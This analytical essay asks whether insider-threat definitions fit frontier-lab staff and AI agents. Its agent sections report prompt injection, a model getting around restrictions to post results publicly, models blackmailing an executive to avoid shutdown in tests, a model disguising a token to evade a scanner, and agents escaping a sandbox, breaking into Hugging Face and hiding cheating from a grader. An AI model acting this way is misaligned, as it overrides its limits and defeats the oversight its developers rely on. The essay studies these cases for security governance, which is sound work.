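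This recommendation again covers the sophisticated insiders of 2025 and adds the people who run the company. But it is meant for the whole industry, and Anthropic states that it cannot commit to following it alone. The company's own plan for the same threshold includes keeping logs of all critical development work and using AI to search them for concerning behaviour by insiders, both human and AI. For weapons risks, it promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3. Anthropic therefore makes no firm promise that it could withstand an engineer with access to the weights.

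The new text includes the word "malicious", but the phrase "other insiders" makes it almost redundant, because the test is whether someone with the most access could do the damage. The new text also concerns harm to the world, whereas CERT's definition concerns harm to the organisation.

### RAND's classes and the other laboratories

The laboratories took much of their vocabulary from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND. It sorts attackers into five classes by capability: amateurs; professional opportunists; cybercrime syndicates and insiders; routine operations by leading state cyber agencies; and those agencies' top-priority operations. Each class has a matching security level, so a company at Security Level 3 (SL3) should be able to stop most insiders and cybercrime syndicates.

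Classing one employee with a criminal gang makes sense if his access helps an attack about as much as the gang's skill does. It works less well when a state recruits him. RAND's report lists bribery, extortion and planting job candidates among the methods an attacker might use. The same engineer therefore belongs to the third class when he acts alone, but to a fourth- or fifth-class operation when foreign officers direct him. Anthropic still uses RAND's levels, and expects a developer to need security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for two of Anthropic's higher thresholds.

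In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind recommends a RAND security level for each dangerous capability, so it largely adopts RAND's placement of insiders.

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is less specific. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it uses to meet California's law on frontier AI and as its public summary under the EU's code of practice, has an entry headed "insider threats". The entry lists screening and training for employees and contractors, monitoring for unusual activity, and limits on what running models can send out, but it does not define an insider or distinguish one kind from another. OpenAI's older policy on severe risks, the *Preparedness Framework*, requires protection against malicious actors "either internal or external" for models at the most dangerous level.

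AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes the framework's security appendix for consisting mostly of principles and themes. The criticism is fair on insiders, because the appendix doesn't make clear whether OpenAI expects to stop an engineer who has access to the weights and acts alone. The wording may change, since OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

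| Document | Insiders covered | What separates one insider from another |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | Insiders in general, in the third of five attacker classes | Capacity, including any state behind them |
| Anthropic, ASL-3 since May 2025 | Employees who cannot reach systems that process weights | Access, and whether a state has compromised them |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 recommendation | Everyone, up to the chief executive | Nothing: the test is the highest level of access |
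| Google DeepMind, 2025 | As in RAND's levels | As in RAND's levels |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | Employees and contractors | Nothing |

Sorting insiders by access suits these policies because a laboratory can list who is able to copy the weights but not who wants to, and stolen weights are equally dangerous whether the thief acted from greed or fear. After an incident, however, the company has to decide what to do about a person, and the policies have no terms for that decision. It then has to use the older categories, which fit some of its staff much better than others.

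### An engineer who copies files

An engineer who copies documents to sell them or to help a rival fits the category of malicious insider. Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, is one example. US prosecutors charged him in March 2024, and a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. He copied files describing the chips and software that Google uses to train large AI models. According to the indictment, he pasted their contents into a notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. Meanwhile he was working with technology companies in China, and a colleague scanned his badge at a Google building to make it look as though he was there.

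Ding would count as an insider threat under the existing categories of CERT, CISA, INSA and the Ponemon Institute. He had authorised access and used it to take intellectual property, he stood to gain, and the way he moved the files is hard to explain as carelessness. The laboratories' own standards fit his case less well. The ASL-3 standard is about model weights, and his files contained designs for the machines that produce them.

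A move to a direct competitor can look much the same. In August 2025 xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, sued a former engineer, alleging that he copied confidential files before leaving for OpenAI. If the allegation is true, he resembles the departing engineers in CERT's collection.

### Methods in a researcher's head

Suppose Nadia, a researcher, has spent two years working out how to train a model with half the usual computing power. She resigns, returns her laptop, copies nothing and joins a competitor. Within a month, her new team is trying a similar approach. Her old employer may have lost more than Ding's files were worth to Google, but a search of her downloads would not reveal the loss.

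The clause about using access does not fit Nadia, because she has no access by the time she does any damage. CISA's wording also covers an understanding of the organisation, but Nadia mostly understands how to train models, and she would know that wherever she worked. A criterion based on privileged knowledge fits better, as long as her employer can identify which parts of her expertise belong to it.

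When Meta hired several OpenAI researchers in the summer of 2025, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff in a message published by Wired that it felt "as if someone has broken into our home and stolen something". The researchers were entitled to change jobs, and nobody accused them of theft.

The argument for keeping the old category is that a memorised trade secret is still a trade secret. If Nadia signed a confidentiality agreement and then writes out her old employer's exact training recipe for her new one, she has taken intellectual property just as if she had carried it out on a drive. CERT's heading covers her if the employer treats her earlier access as how she took it.

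That works for a recipe but badly for her sense of which experiments are a waste of time, which may be the most valuable thing she has and which she could hardly avoid using. The law in California, where many of the laboratories are, also favours the researcher. It voids most non-compete agreements, and the state's courts do not generally bar people from a new job merely because they would inevitably use what they know. A laboratory that treated departures like Nadia's as insider incidents would be recording lawful behaviour. Because NPSA applies "insider threat" to anyone likely to cause loss, a strict reader could apply the term to every good researcher with an offer from elsewhere.

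It seems better to treat what Nadia knows as a risk than to list her as a threat. Her employer can then reduce the loss before she resigns by limiting how much any one person learns. Anthropic's planned ASL-3 controls included clearance levels for information such as training techniques and hyperparameters, the settings that govern a training run. Such limits slow research, because researchers who cannot see each other's results will repeat each other's failures. A laboratory may reasonably accept some of the risk so that research goes faster.

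### Disclosing a safety concern

Leila, another invented employee, tests new models for dangerous abilities. She finds that her laboratory released a model without running all the tests it had promised in its published safety policy, and that the results it did obtain were worrying. She sends the results to a regulator, although the company's rules make all test results confidential.

Leila meets INSA's definition because she has broken company policy, and CERT's because the company could be fined. The federal exclusion for lawful whistleblowing does not apply to her because she works at a private company.

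California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, helps by barring developers of frontier models from preventing certain disclosures by "covered employees" or retaliating for them. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has violated the Act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with power to investigate. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and keep those who use it informed about what happens.

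A catastrophic risk under the Act is a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Most employee concerns will fall well short of this. Leila has an easier route, because the Act also requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so skipping a test may itself be a violation.

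| Disclosure | Do SB 53's whistleblower rules protect it? |
|---|---|
| Leila tells the Attorney General that the company skipped tests its framework required | Yes, if her belief is reasonable |
| Leila gives the same evidence to a newspaper | No |
| An accountant at the laboratory tells the Attorney General the same thing | Probably not, because managing such risks is not his job |
| Leila tells the Attorney General that the model gives poor medical advice | Probably not, unless this also breaks the Act |

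Other laws fill some of the gaps. An older section of California's Labor Code protects any employee who reports to a government agency or a supervisor what they reasonably believe to be a breach of the law. It would probably cover the accountant. Since 2016, federal law has given people immunity from trade secret claims when they disclose a secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation. These laws generally do not protect the newspaper leak.

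Anthropic lets staff report breaches of its policy anonymously, and promises to protect them from retaliation and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them raising safety concerns in public. OpenAI lets any employee raise concerns about breaches of its framework through its Raising Concerns Policy. Such a promise about non-disparagement agreements would let Leila say publicly that she thought the tests were inadequate, but it wouldn't release her from her duty to keep the results confidential.

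OpenAI's dismissal of the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 shows how easily one act can be described in two ways. He says the company accused him of leaking because he had shared a planning document on safety with three outside researchers for comment, and that it had earlier warned him over a memo to board members about weak security. OpenAI has said that raising concerns with the board did not lead to his departure. Outsiders can't tell which account is right. Under either account, an incident form with a single box for "leak" would have omitted what the two sides disagree about.

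There is a serious argument for keeping such disclosures inside the insider threat programme, at least at first. Anyone who leaks information can claim a safety concern. Some safety information is also dangerous in itself. A description of how to make a model explain nerve agent production is evidence of a problem, but it also tells readers how to exploit it. A company can't know which kind of disclosure it has until somebody examines it.

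This supports an investigation. It also supports the law's preference for telling officials rather than the public, because the Attorney General can read the instructions without publishing them. But it doesn't support keeping Leila in the annual count of insider incidents once the company knows what she did. A laboratory's programme needs a written exclusion for protected disclosures and a rule for handling cases where monitoring flags someone who is gathering evidence.

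Tighter security can also make concerns harder to raise. Until July 2026, Anthropic promised to share its unredacted risk reports with all staff who had regular clearance. It now promises to share them with at least 200 employees and give the rest a minimally redacted version, because some of the material is too sensitive to share as widely. The change reduces the number of people who could leak the full report, but also the number who can compare it with the public version. Anthropic relies on employees who have read both to object if the public version leaves out too much.

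### An executive with the authority to do harm

Graham runs an imaginary laboratory. His safety team warns him that a new model could help criminals shut down power grids. He listens, judges the risk acceptable and releases the model. The company makes a lot of money, and eight months later a hospital in another country loses power during an attack planned with the model's help.

Graham is an insider under every definition in this comparison, but he is much harder to classify as an insider threat. His decision benefited the organisation, so the clause naming it as the victim does not apply. He broke no policy, so INSA's main clause does not apply either.

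The laboratories' rules give their chief executives this kind of authority on purpose. Under OpenAI's framework, the chief executive or a person he designates makes all final decisions, including whether to accept any remaining risk. He appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group, which advises him, and can decide without it. The board can reverse his decisions. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI's later account of its process, says that the group "may" review the company's determinations about safeguards and that a board committee oversees them. At Anthropic, the chief executive decides together with the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, and they report the decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body. The board and the Trust must both approve a decision in advance if it rests largely on the argument that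 competitors' models already pose similar risks.

Many people would reply that Graham is a governance problem and that insider threat programmes should not deal with him. Boards, regulators and courts exist to deal with executives who put the public at risk. A security team is badly placed to do this because he can fire its members. And if the attack leads to lawsuits, CERT's definition covers him after all, since his decision could negatively affect the company.

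This argument seems right about the decision to release the model. Calling that decision an insider incident would achieve less than a good board could. But the argument relies on somebody outside the company having real power, and SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which a large laboratory could easily treat as a business expense.

The reply is much less convincing if Graham acts in secret, because the board can't reverse a decision it doesn't know about. Suppose he asks two engineers to make him a private copy of the model without its safeguards and uses it to find embarrassing material about a regulator, or has them train the next model to favour his interests in ways that customers will not notice. These acts call for the ordinary tools of an insider programme, such as logs, limited permissions and a second person's approval. For the most capable models, Anthropic recommends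 that developers account for both risks: internal tools with fewer restrictions than their products, and unauthorised changes to models.

The word "unauthorised" doesn't fit Graham's case well, because he is the person entitled to grant permission. If he can approve his own request, nothing he does exceeds his access, much as a President who may declassify any memo can't leak one. Hunker and Probst make the related point that the insiders an organisation trusts most are the hardest case. Detection software flags behaviour outside a person's normal permissions, but Graham's permissions cover almost everything, and the staff who read the alerts work for him.

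A definition can solve this only if the company first divides the authority. If changes to a model's training objectives need the agreement of a named board member, Graham's instruction to the two engineers is unauthorised and they have a reason to refuse it. The company would also have to keep the logs where he could not delete them. Reporting channels need to bypass the person being reported. Anthropic's policy requires a report about the Responsible Scaling Officer to reach at least one board member, but the policy itself contains no matching rule for a report about the chief executive.

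### Weights exposed by mistake

An engineer moving files between two storage systems tries to share a folder with her team but accidentally makes it readable by anyone on the internet. The folder holds the weights of an unreleased model, and a stranger who scans for open folders finds it that night.

This report documents no such accident at a leading laboratory, but two leaks show why one would be hard to undo. In early 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model, and within about a week someone had posted them on a public forum, from which they spread. In January 2024 a model from the French company Mistral appeared online, and its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, attributed the leak to an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer. Neither leak was clearly due to carelessness, but in both cases the developer could not get the weights back. The Mistral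 leak also came from a customer's employee, and a standard limited to internal employees would not cover that person.

Priya fits CERT's definition of an unintentional insider threat exactly, and CISA would call her accidental. But an accident like hers can be as serious as a theft, though many programmes assume accidents are minor when they set priorities. A stranger who has the weights can do anything with them that a buyer could have done. Anthropic notes that people can probably bypass or remove a model's safeguards with further training, so the ones Priya's colleagues built in would not stop the stranger for long.

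A mistake can carry as much risk as theft. In a hypothetical example, a laboratory estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that an employee steals the weights. It also estimates a 1 in 100 chance each year of a mistake like Priya's, with a 1 in 10 chance that someone copies the files before anybody notices. Each route then has a 1 in 1,000 chance a year of causing the same loss. A budget spent almost entirely on vetting and investigating staff would leave half the risk unaddressed.

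The laboratories' categories fit Priya's case less well than the general ones do. Anthropic's footnote defines insider risk by access and does not mention intent. Priya works with the weights every day, so on a literal reading her mistake is a "sophisticated insider risk", which the ASL-3 standard excludes. Anthropic almost certainly did not mean to exclude typing errors. The stranger probably counts as an opportunistic outside attacker, who is in scope, so the company would still have to show that it was protected against him. A sentence in the footnote distinguishing theft from error would remove the doubt.

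SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights counts as one only if it results in death or bodily injury. When the stranger downloads Priya's folder, nobody has been hurt, so that part of the Act would not require a report, although this is when a warning would be most useful.

The best defence of the existing categories is that model weights are less special than they look. Nobody can retrieve a leaked medical record either, and employers classify those leaks as accidents while still taking them seriously. In the Ponemon Institute's figures, the average negligent incident costs about as much as the average malicious one. On this view, the category is fine and the laboratory only needs to record how valuable the exposed asset was.

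That seems correct, and it makes Priya's case the smallest mismatch of the four. Her employer can still describe what she did as "accidental", as long as it doesn't use the word to decide how urgently to respond. The first few hours matter most. If the weights take up one terabyte, a stranger with a one-gigabit-per-second connection could download them in a little over two hours. An alarm that closed the folder within ten minutes would therefore prevent most of the harm, but a review on Monday morning would be too late to prevent any. Requiring a second person's approval to share that folder would have stopped Priya, and it would also stop a thief acting alone.

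## AI agents as insiders

Frontier AI laboratories give AI agents many of the permissions they give engineers. Depending on the job, an agent may read internal documents, change code or start training runs. If it posts a secret on the internet, the laboratory loses as much as if an employee had posted it. But CERT, CISA and most other bodies define insiders as people, so an incident form based on their definitions has no obvious place for the agent.

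### Agents under the definitions

*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) reduces the American definitions of an insider to two elements: authorised access to something important, and actions that can damage national security, intentionally or not. AI models clearly have such access. According to the memo, the US Department of War runs them on classified networks, and its GenAI.mil platform has reached more than 1.3 million users. The evidence of damage is thinner, because most of the memo's examples of sabotage, leaking and blackmail come from research tests. Pistillo and colleagues caution that models may not behave the same way in real use.

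In the national policy, "wittingly or unwittingly" is probably meant to describe a result rather than a state of mind. If so, classifying an AI agent under the policy doesn't require deciding whether software can know anything.

The main obstacle to classifying AI agents as insiders is the word for the actor, which is "individual" in CERT's definition and "person" in those of CISA, NPSA, INSA and the task force. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, define an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, and propose replacing "person" with "entity" to cover AI. This small edit leaves the word "betrays", which suggests a choice. They list four supposed cases of AI insiders and argue that three of them can be explained without a human-like intention to deceive. The same edit would work better in NPSA's current definition, because it requires only access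 or knowledge.

Beebe and Chang (2019), in *Cybersecurity*, count any trusted actor on a network as an insider, including phones, embedded devices and software.

| Definition | Actor | Does an AI agent count? |
|---|---|---|
| CERT | An individual | Not as written |
| CISA, NPSA, INSA and the task force | A person | Not as written |
| Bishop, 2005 | A trusted entity that can break a rule | Yes |
| Martin and Mercer, adapted to AI | An entity that betrays trust | Only if software can betray trust |
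| Beebe and Chang | Any trusted actor on a network | Yes, and so does a phone |

Beebe and Chang's version seems too broad, for the same reason as CISA's "indirect" threats. A webcam with a weak password is a vulnerability that somebody else exploits. An agent chooses its own steps towards a goal and can use its permissions in ways nobody planned, so it is reasonable to ask which type of human insider it resembles.

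### An agent misled by planted instructions

Suppose an agent at a laboratory sorts incoming email and can search internal files. An outsider sends a message containing an instruction to send back a list of unreleased models, and the agent does. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

The agent resembles Irene, who read her password to a caller posing as the help desk. It had legitimate access, an outsider deceived it, and it served the outsider's purpose without any sign of wanting to. In 2019, Beebe and Chang likened a manipulated AI to an unwitting human insider. The agent would fit CERT's category of unintentional insider threat if that category covered software.

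The comparison with Irene is weaker when it comes to preventing a repeat. She will probably be suspicious of the next such call, and some of her colleagues would not have believed the first one. Copies of the same model are likely to respond to the same text in similar ways, and if the model is sold publicly, the outsider can practise on it first. An attack on an agent can also be harder to trace. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes how a document that an agent finds in a routine web search can corrupt its long-term memory and change what it does in an unrelated session weeks later. An investigator can ask Irene about unusual phone calls, but may not know which of the thousands of documents an agent has read caused the change.

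Morey Haber of BeyondTrust told Alger about an older term for this problem, the "confused deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer permissions tricks into misusing its own. The term describes the agent better than "unwitting insider" does, because it places the fault in a design that lets the agent treat a stranger's text as an instruction. VERIS's label for Irene, a compromised asset, also describes the agent accurately, though it is a cold way to describe a person.

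### An agent that exceeds its permissions to finish a task

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 20 July 2026) describes a test of an internal model on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a significant improvement. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal messaging service, but the contest's instructions asked for results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model followed the contest's instructions, spending about an hour finding a way around restrictions that blocked outside access. Earlier models had given up on posting their results when they met such restrictions.

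OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen the method, and six later record-setting entries cited it. One came from Claude Opus 4.7, a model made by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic that another company was running in the same contest. Nobody had meant to reveal anything to a rival, but the disclosure could not be reversed.

The closest human case is the engineer who released a change without the required review. Judged by the questions applied earlier to people, the model's act looks deliberate, the rule was in its instructions, and nothing suggests that it was trying to harm OpenAI. CISA would call this negligence if a person had done it. The model also spent an hour getting past a barrier, which is hard to describe as a slip.

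However, the model had two conflicting instructions and may have given priority to the wrong one, rather than disregarding the rule as the engineer did. OpenAI also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training them to remember kept them within their limits for longer. If the order to use only Slack no longer affected the model by the time it posted, the model was closer to the tired employee who emailed a forecast to the wrong address. It is unclear from OpenAI's account which description is right.

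The remedies differ too. An employer would ask the engineer why he didn't wait, and might discipline him. OpenAI paused internal access to the model, retrained it, and added a monitor that checks a whole sequence of actions and can stop the session. Unlike a reprimand, which changes one engineer at most, the retraining changed every later copy of the model.

### An agent that knowingly acts against its developer

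*Agentic Misalignment*, which Anthropic published in June 2025, is the best-known early test of this possibility, and its subtitle presents language models as possible insider threats. The researchers gave 16 models from several developers a harmless business goal and control of an email account at an imaginary company. In one scenario, the emails showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs and GPT-4.1 in 80%. Telling the models not to do such things lowered the rates, but not to zero.

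Critics objected that the scenario was contrived. The emails gave the model a reason to act and a secret to use, and left it few other ways to protect its goal. Anthropic acknowledged that it had not seen such behaviour in real use. Some evidence also suggested that the models responded to the artificiality. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in about 55% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was being tested. The experiment may therefore have understated the danger in a real office, but the model's stated belief may also have been a by-product of what it was already going to do.

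Anthropic has since reported that Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, and its later models do not blackmail anyone in this test. This is only modestly reassuring, because the scenario is public and a developer can train a model on similar ones. Researchers still use versions of the test. The scoring instructions in *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) count a response as blackmail only if the model contacts the victim directly and implies that it will leak personal information unless they comply. Considering blackmail doesn't count, nor does reporting the victim to someone else. This scoring is sensible because it depends on what the model did rather than on a motive that nobody can observe.

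It also reveals a weakness in how Pistillo and colleagues match model behaviour to insider categories. They classify blackmail as a possible unauthorised disclosure, specifically a leak. But a blackmailer threatens to disclose something, and if the victim gives in, nothing is disclosed.

OpenAI's 2026 reports give better evidence, because they describe work that OpenAI had not designed as a test of loyalty. In one case, a model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a security scanner blocked it from using an access token, the model disguised the token. It wrote in its reasoning, and in its comments to the user, that it was doing this to get around the scanner.

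An investigator can therefore show that an agent acted knowingly in the limited sense that its reasoning identified a control and it then changed its method to defeat that control. Martin and Mercer warn against reading more into such text, because a model produces its "reasoning" by statistical prediction and the text may not be a literal account of how it reached its answer. They add that people's explanations of their own decisions are not always reliable either. Still, when a stated plan closely matches the next action, the text is useful evidence of what the agent was doing, even if it proves nothing about the agent's motives.

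This agent most resembles a malicious insider who hides his tracks, such as the employee who set up virtual machines to get data past the financial firm's controls. Unlike that employee, the agent was open with its user about its purpose even though it deceived a scanner, which would be very odd in a thief. It also stood to gain nothing it could keep, except perhaps success at the task.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

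In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws and had deliberately switched off some safeguards. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the agents escaped their isolated environment and looked online for answers to the test. They found login credentials that Hugging Face's users had exposed, used them to reach its internal systems, and downloaded four private code repositories.

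For Hugging Face, this was an outside attack. It had not employed the agents or given them access, and under Verizon's rules the actors would be external. In the terms used for people, the agents were masqueraders. The Ponemon Institute's rule on stolen credentials could still make this an insider incident at Hugging Face, even though the agents started with logins belonging to its users.

For OpenAI, the incident began with access it had granted the agents, a shared login to a service that supplied software packages. In May, agents began using that login to leave notes for one another, which required no hacking. By late June they had obtained administrator rights that nobody had given them, and in early July their activity made the service unavailable. Only the first stage was purely misuse of granted access, since the later stages were break-ins by agents already inside.

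The hospital guard who led a hacking group is a close human parallel, since he too used the access he had to gain access he lacked, and then attacked an outside target. Intel's "outward sympathiser" is a less close parallel, because the agents were trying to pass the test and had no cause to support.

Both companies played down malice. Fortune (2026) reported OpenAI's statement that the models were acting only "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem". Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's own account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Fortune went further, claiming in a heading that the AI didn't know it was hacking. OpenAI's later findings make that harder to accept. Some of the models tried to alter their outputs or message records to hide their cheating from the automated grader, and they stated this aim explicitly in their reasoning. OpenAI found little evidence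 that they tried to deceive human reviewers. The models could therefore have known they were cheating without wishing to harm Hugging Face.

The number of insiders is also unclear. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), the research institute METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and roughly 700 had attacked Hugging Face. The agents ran on two models, so OpenAI could count hundreds of insiders, two, or a single group. Staff are easy to count because each person has a name and usually a badge. A useful record of an agent would identify the model, the particular run and the employee who started it, since shutting down one run does little if the next copy behaves the same way.

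Definitions that include former insiders raise a related difficulty, because a model can carry what it picked up in training into every later copy. An employer can't erase what a departing engineer remembers either, but the engineer takes it to one new job at a time. After the July outage, OpenAI rebuilt the service and removed the shared login, but agents then found a new way to leave notes. OpenAI had trained the model behind them while the earlier notes were in use.

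OpenAI concluded that such behaviour does "not always fit neatly" into traditional categories of safety or security incident. It attributes the behaviour to a combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their notes. OpenAI's explanation resembles Greitzer and colleagues' argument that working conditions contribute to human error.

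### Guidance that mentions models

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) comes close to treating a model as an insider. Its security chapter includes insider threats among the dangers developers have to address. ASIS International, an association for security professionals, lists four requirements under insider threats. Developers have to check the backgrounds of people who could reach unreleased weights, train staff to recognise insider threats, and look for signs of tampering in training data. They also have to keep models in isolated environments "to reduce the risk of self-exfiltration", which means a model copying its own weights to somewhere outside the developer's control.

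The code therefore counts at least one act by a model as an insider threat, but that is the only such act in ASIS's list of the requirements. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for test answers, not a way to copy themselves. They were already in an isolated environment, which should still have stopped them, but they found a way out. Signing the code is also voluntary for developers, according to the European Commission.

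CISA's revised guide of September 2026 has no equivalent, if SecureWorld is right that its AI material covers only the deception of staff. Pistillo and colleagues describe a similar gap in US government programmes, which vet and monitor cleared people but were not designed for models. They recommend testing models for misuse of access before deployment, monitoring them continuously, and setting out in advance what behaviour would end a model's access.

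Employers are divided on whether AI agents count as insiders. SecurityBuzz's *AI Is Reshaping Risk Faster Than Strategy Can Catch Up* cites a survey in which only 19% of respondents classed AI agents as equivalent to human insiders. In Gurucul's survey, 45% counted AI tools as insider risk, but it is easier to agree that a tool adds to insider risk than that it is equivalent to an employee.

### The case for calling agents insiders

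The practical argument for calling AI agents insiders is that they need many of the same controls as people. Haber told Alger that both agents and staff should have only the permissions a task requires, and only for a limited time. He added that software identities often have extensive privileges but receive far less oversight than human users. A company that already reviews its engineers' access every quarter could include its agents in those reviews.

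RUSI's *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, a short commentary by Martin and Mercer, applies the two stages of personnel security to AI agents: screening them before trusting them and monitoring them afterwards. It also predicts that AI insiders will be harder to find than human ones. That may prove true, but for now agents often write down what they are about to do, a weakness human insiders lack. OpenAI estimates that the system it now uses to monitor models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This estimate may be somewhat optimistic because OpenAI made it after learning what to look for.

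The events of July also support planning for agents as one would for a determined employee, who, unlike ordinary software, looks for another way out when an administrator closes the first one. OpenAI blocked the agents' earlier route, resumed its security tests on 7 July, and found that agents had reached the internet again by the next day.

### The case against

Insider categories include human motives, such as the grievance in CISA's definition of an intentional threat. Martin and Mercer point out that AI systems don't act on grievances against their managers. A blog post from ISACA, a professional association for IT governance, says more broadly that the traditional model assumed someone who decides to steal or sabotage. A security team that applied this model to AI agents could spend its time looking for resentment, when it would learn more by checking whether the agent's task was possible.

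For the same reason, Pistillo and colleagues overstate the similarity when they call the risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people. The damage may be the same, but a person's conduct depends much less on the surrounding software. Developers can also rerun a test under different conditions to find out what prevents the harm, which employers cannot do with a person. When OpenAI later ran the same kind of test with the instructions and tools of its commercial products, the tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases.

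Another objection is that the label moves blame from people to software. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. OpenAI's managers had chosen to run the tests without the usual safeguards, and its training had sometimes rewarded models for similar behaviour. A headline about rogue insiders could lead readers to focus mostly on the agents.

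Some evidence suggests that wording matters less than this objection assumes. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 815 people in the United States before and after they read about AI. Some read descriptions in human terms, such as models that "think", and others read more neutral versions. The wording made no substantial difference to their views, including how they ranked the user, the developer and the AI system by responsibility for harm. A separate group who read warnings about catastrophe did change their views, so the experiment could detect a shift. But it tested only a single reading session, and Hou and colleagues leave open whether repeated exposure has an effect. It also didn't test the word "insider", and its participants were members of the public, not investigators filling in a form.

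The objection is stronger for records. If a form has one box for the actor and someone writes "AI agent" in it, the record omits the people who set the task and ignored the alerts. Human insiders can also share responsibility with their employers, but an agent cannot meaningfully bear any, because nobody can sue it and revoking its access does not punish it.

Some would prefer to classify all these cases as software faults. This puts the focus on the developer, who is usually the only one able to fix the problem, and it fits the misled email agent and the model that lost track of its instructions. It fits the Hugging Face agents less well, because an engineer who treats their behaviour as an ordinary bug may close the route they used and assume the problem is over, which is roughly what happened in early July.

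It is better to treat agents as insiders when deciding who can access what, but not to count them as human insiders when recording incidents. An entry for the July break-in could then list the agents as the actors and passing a test as the apparent purpose, with "not applicable" under grievance or personal gain. It should also record human decisions, such as the one on 27 June, when an alert led OpenAI's staff to the agents' message board and the team on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.
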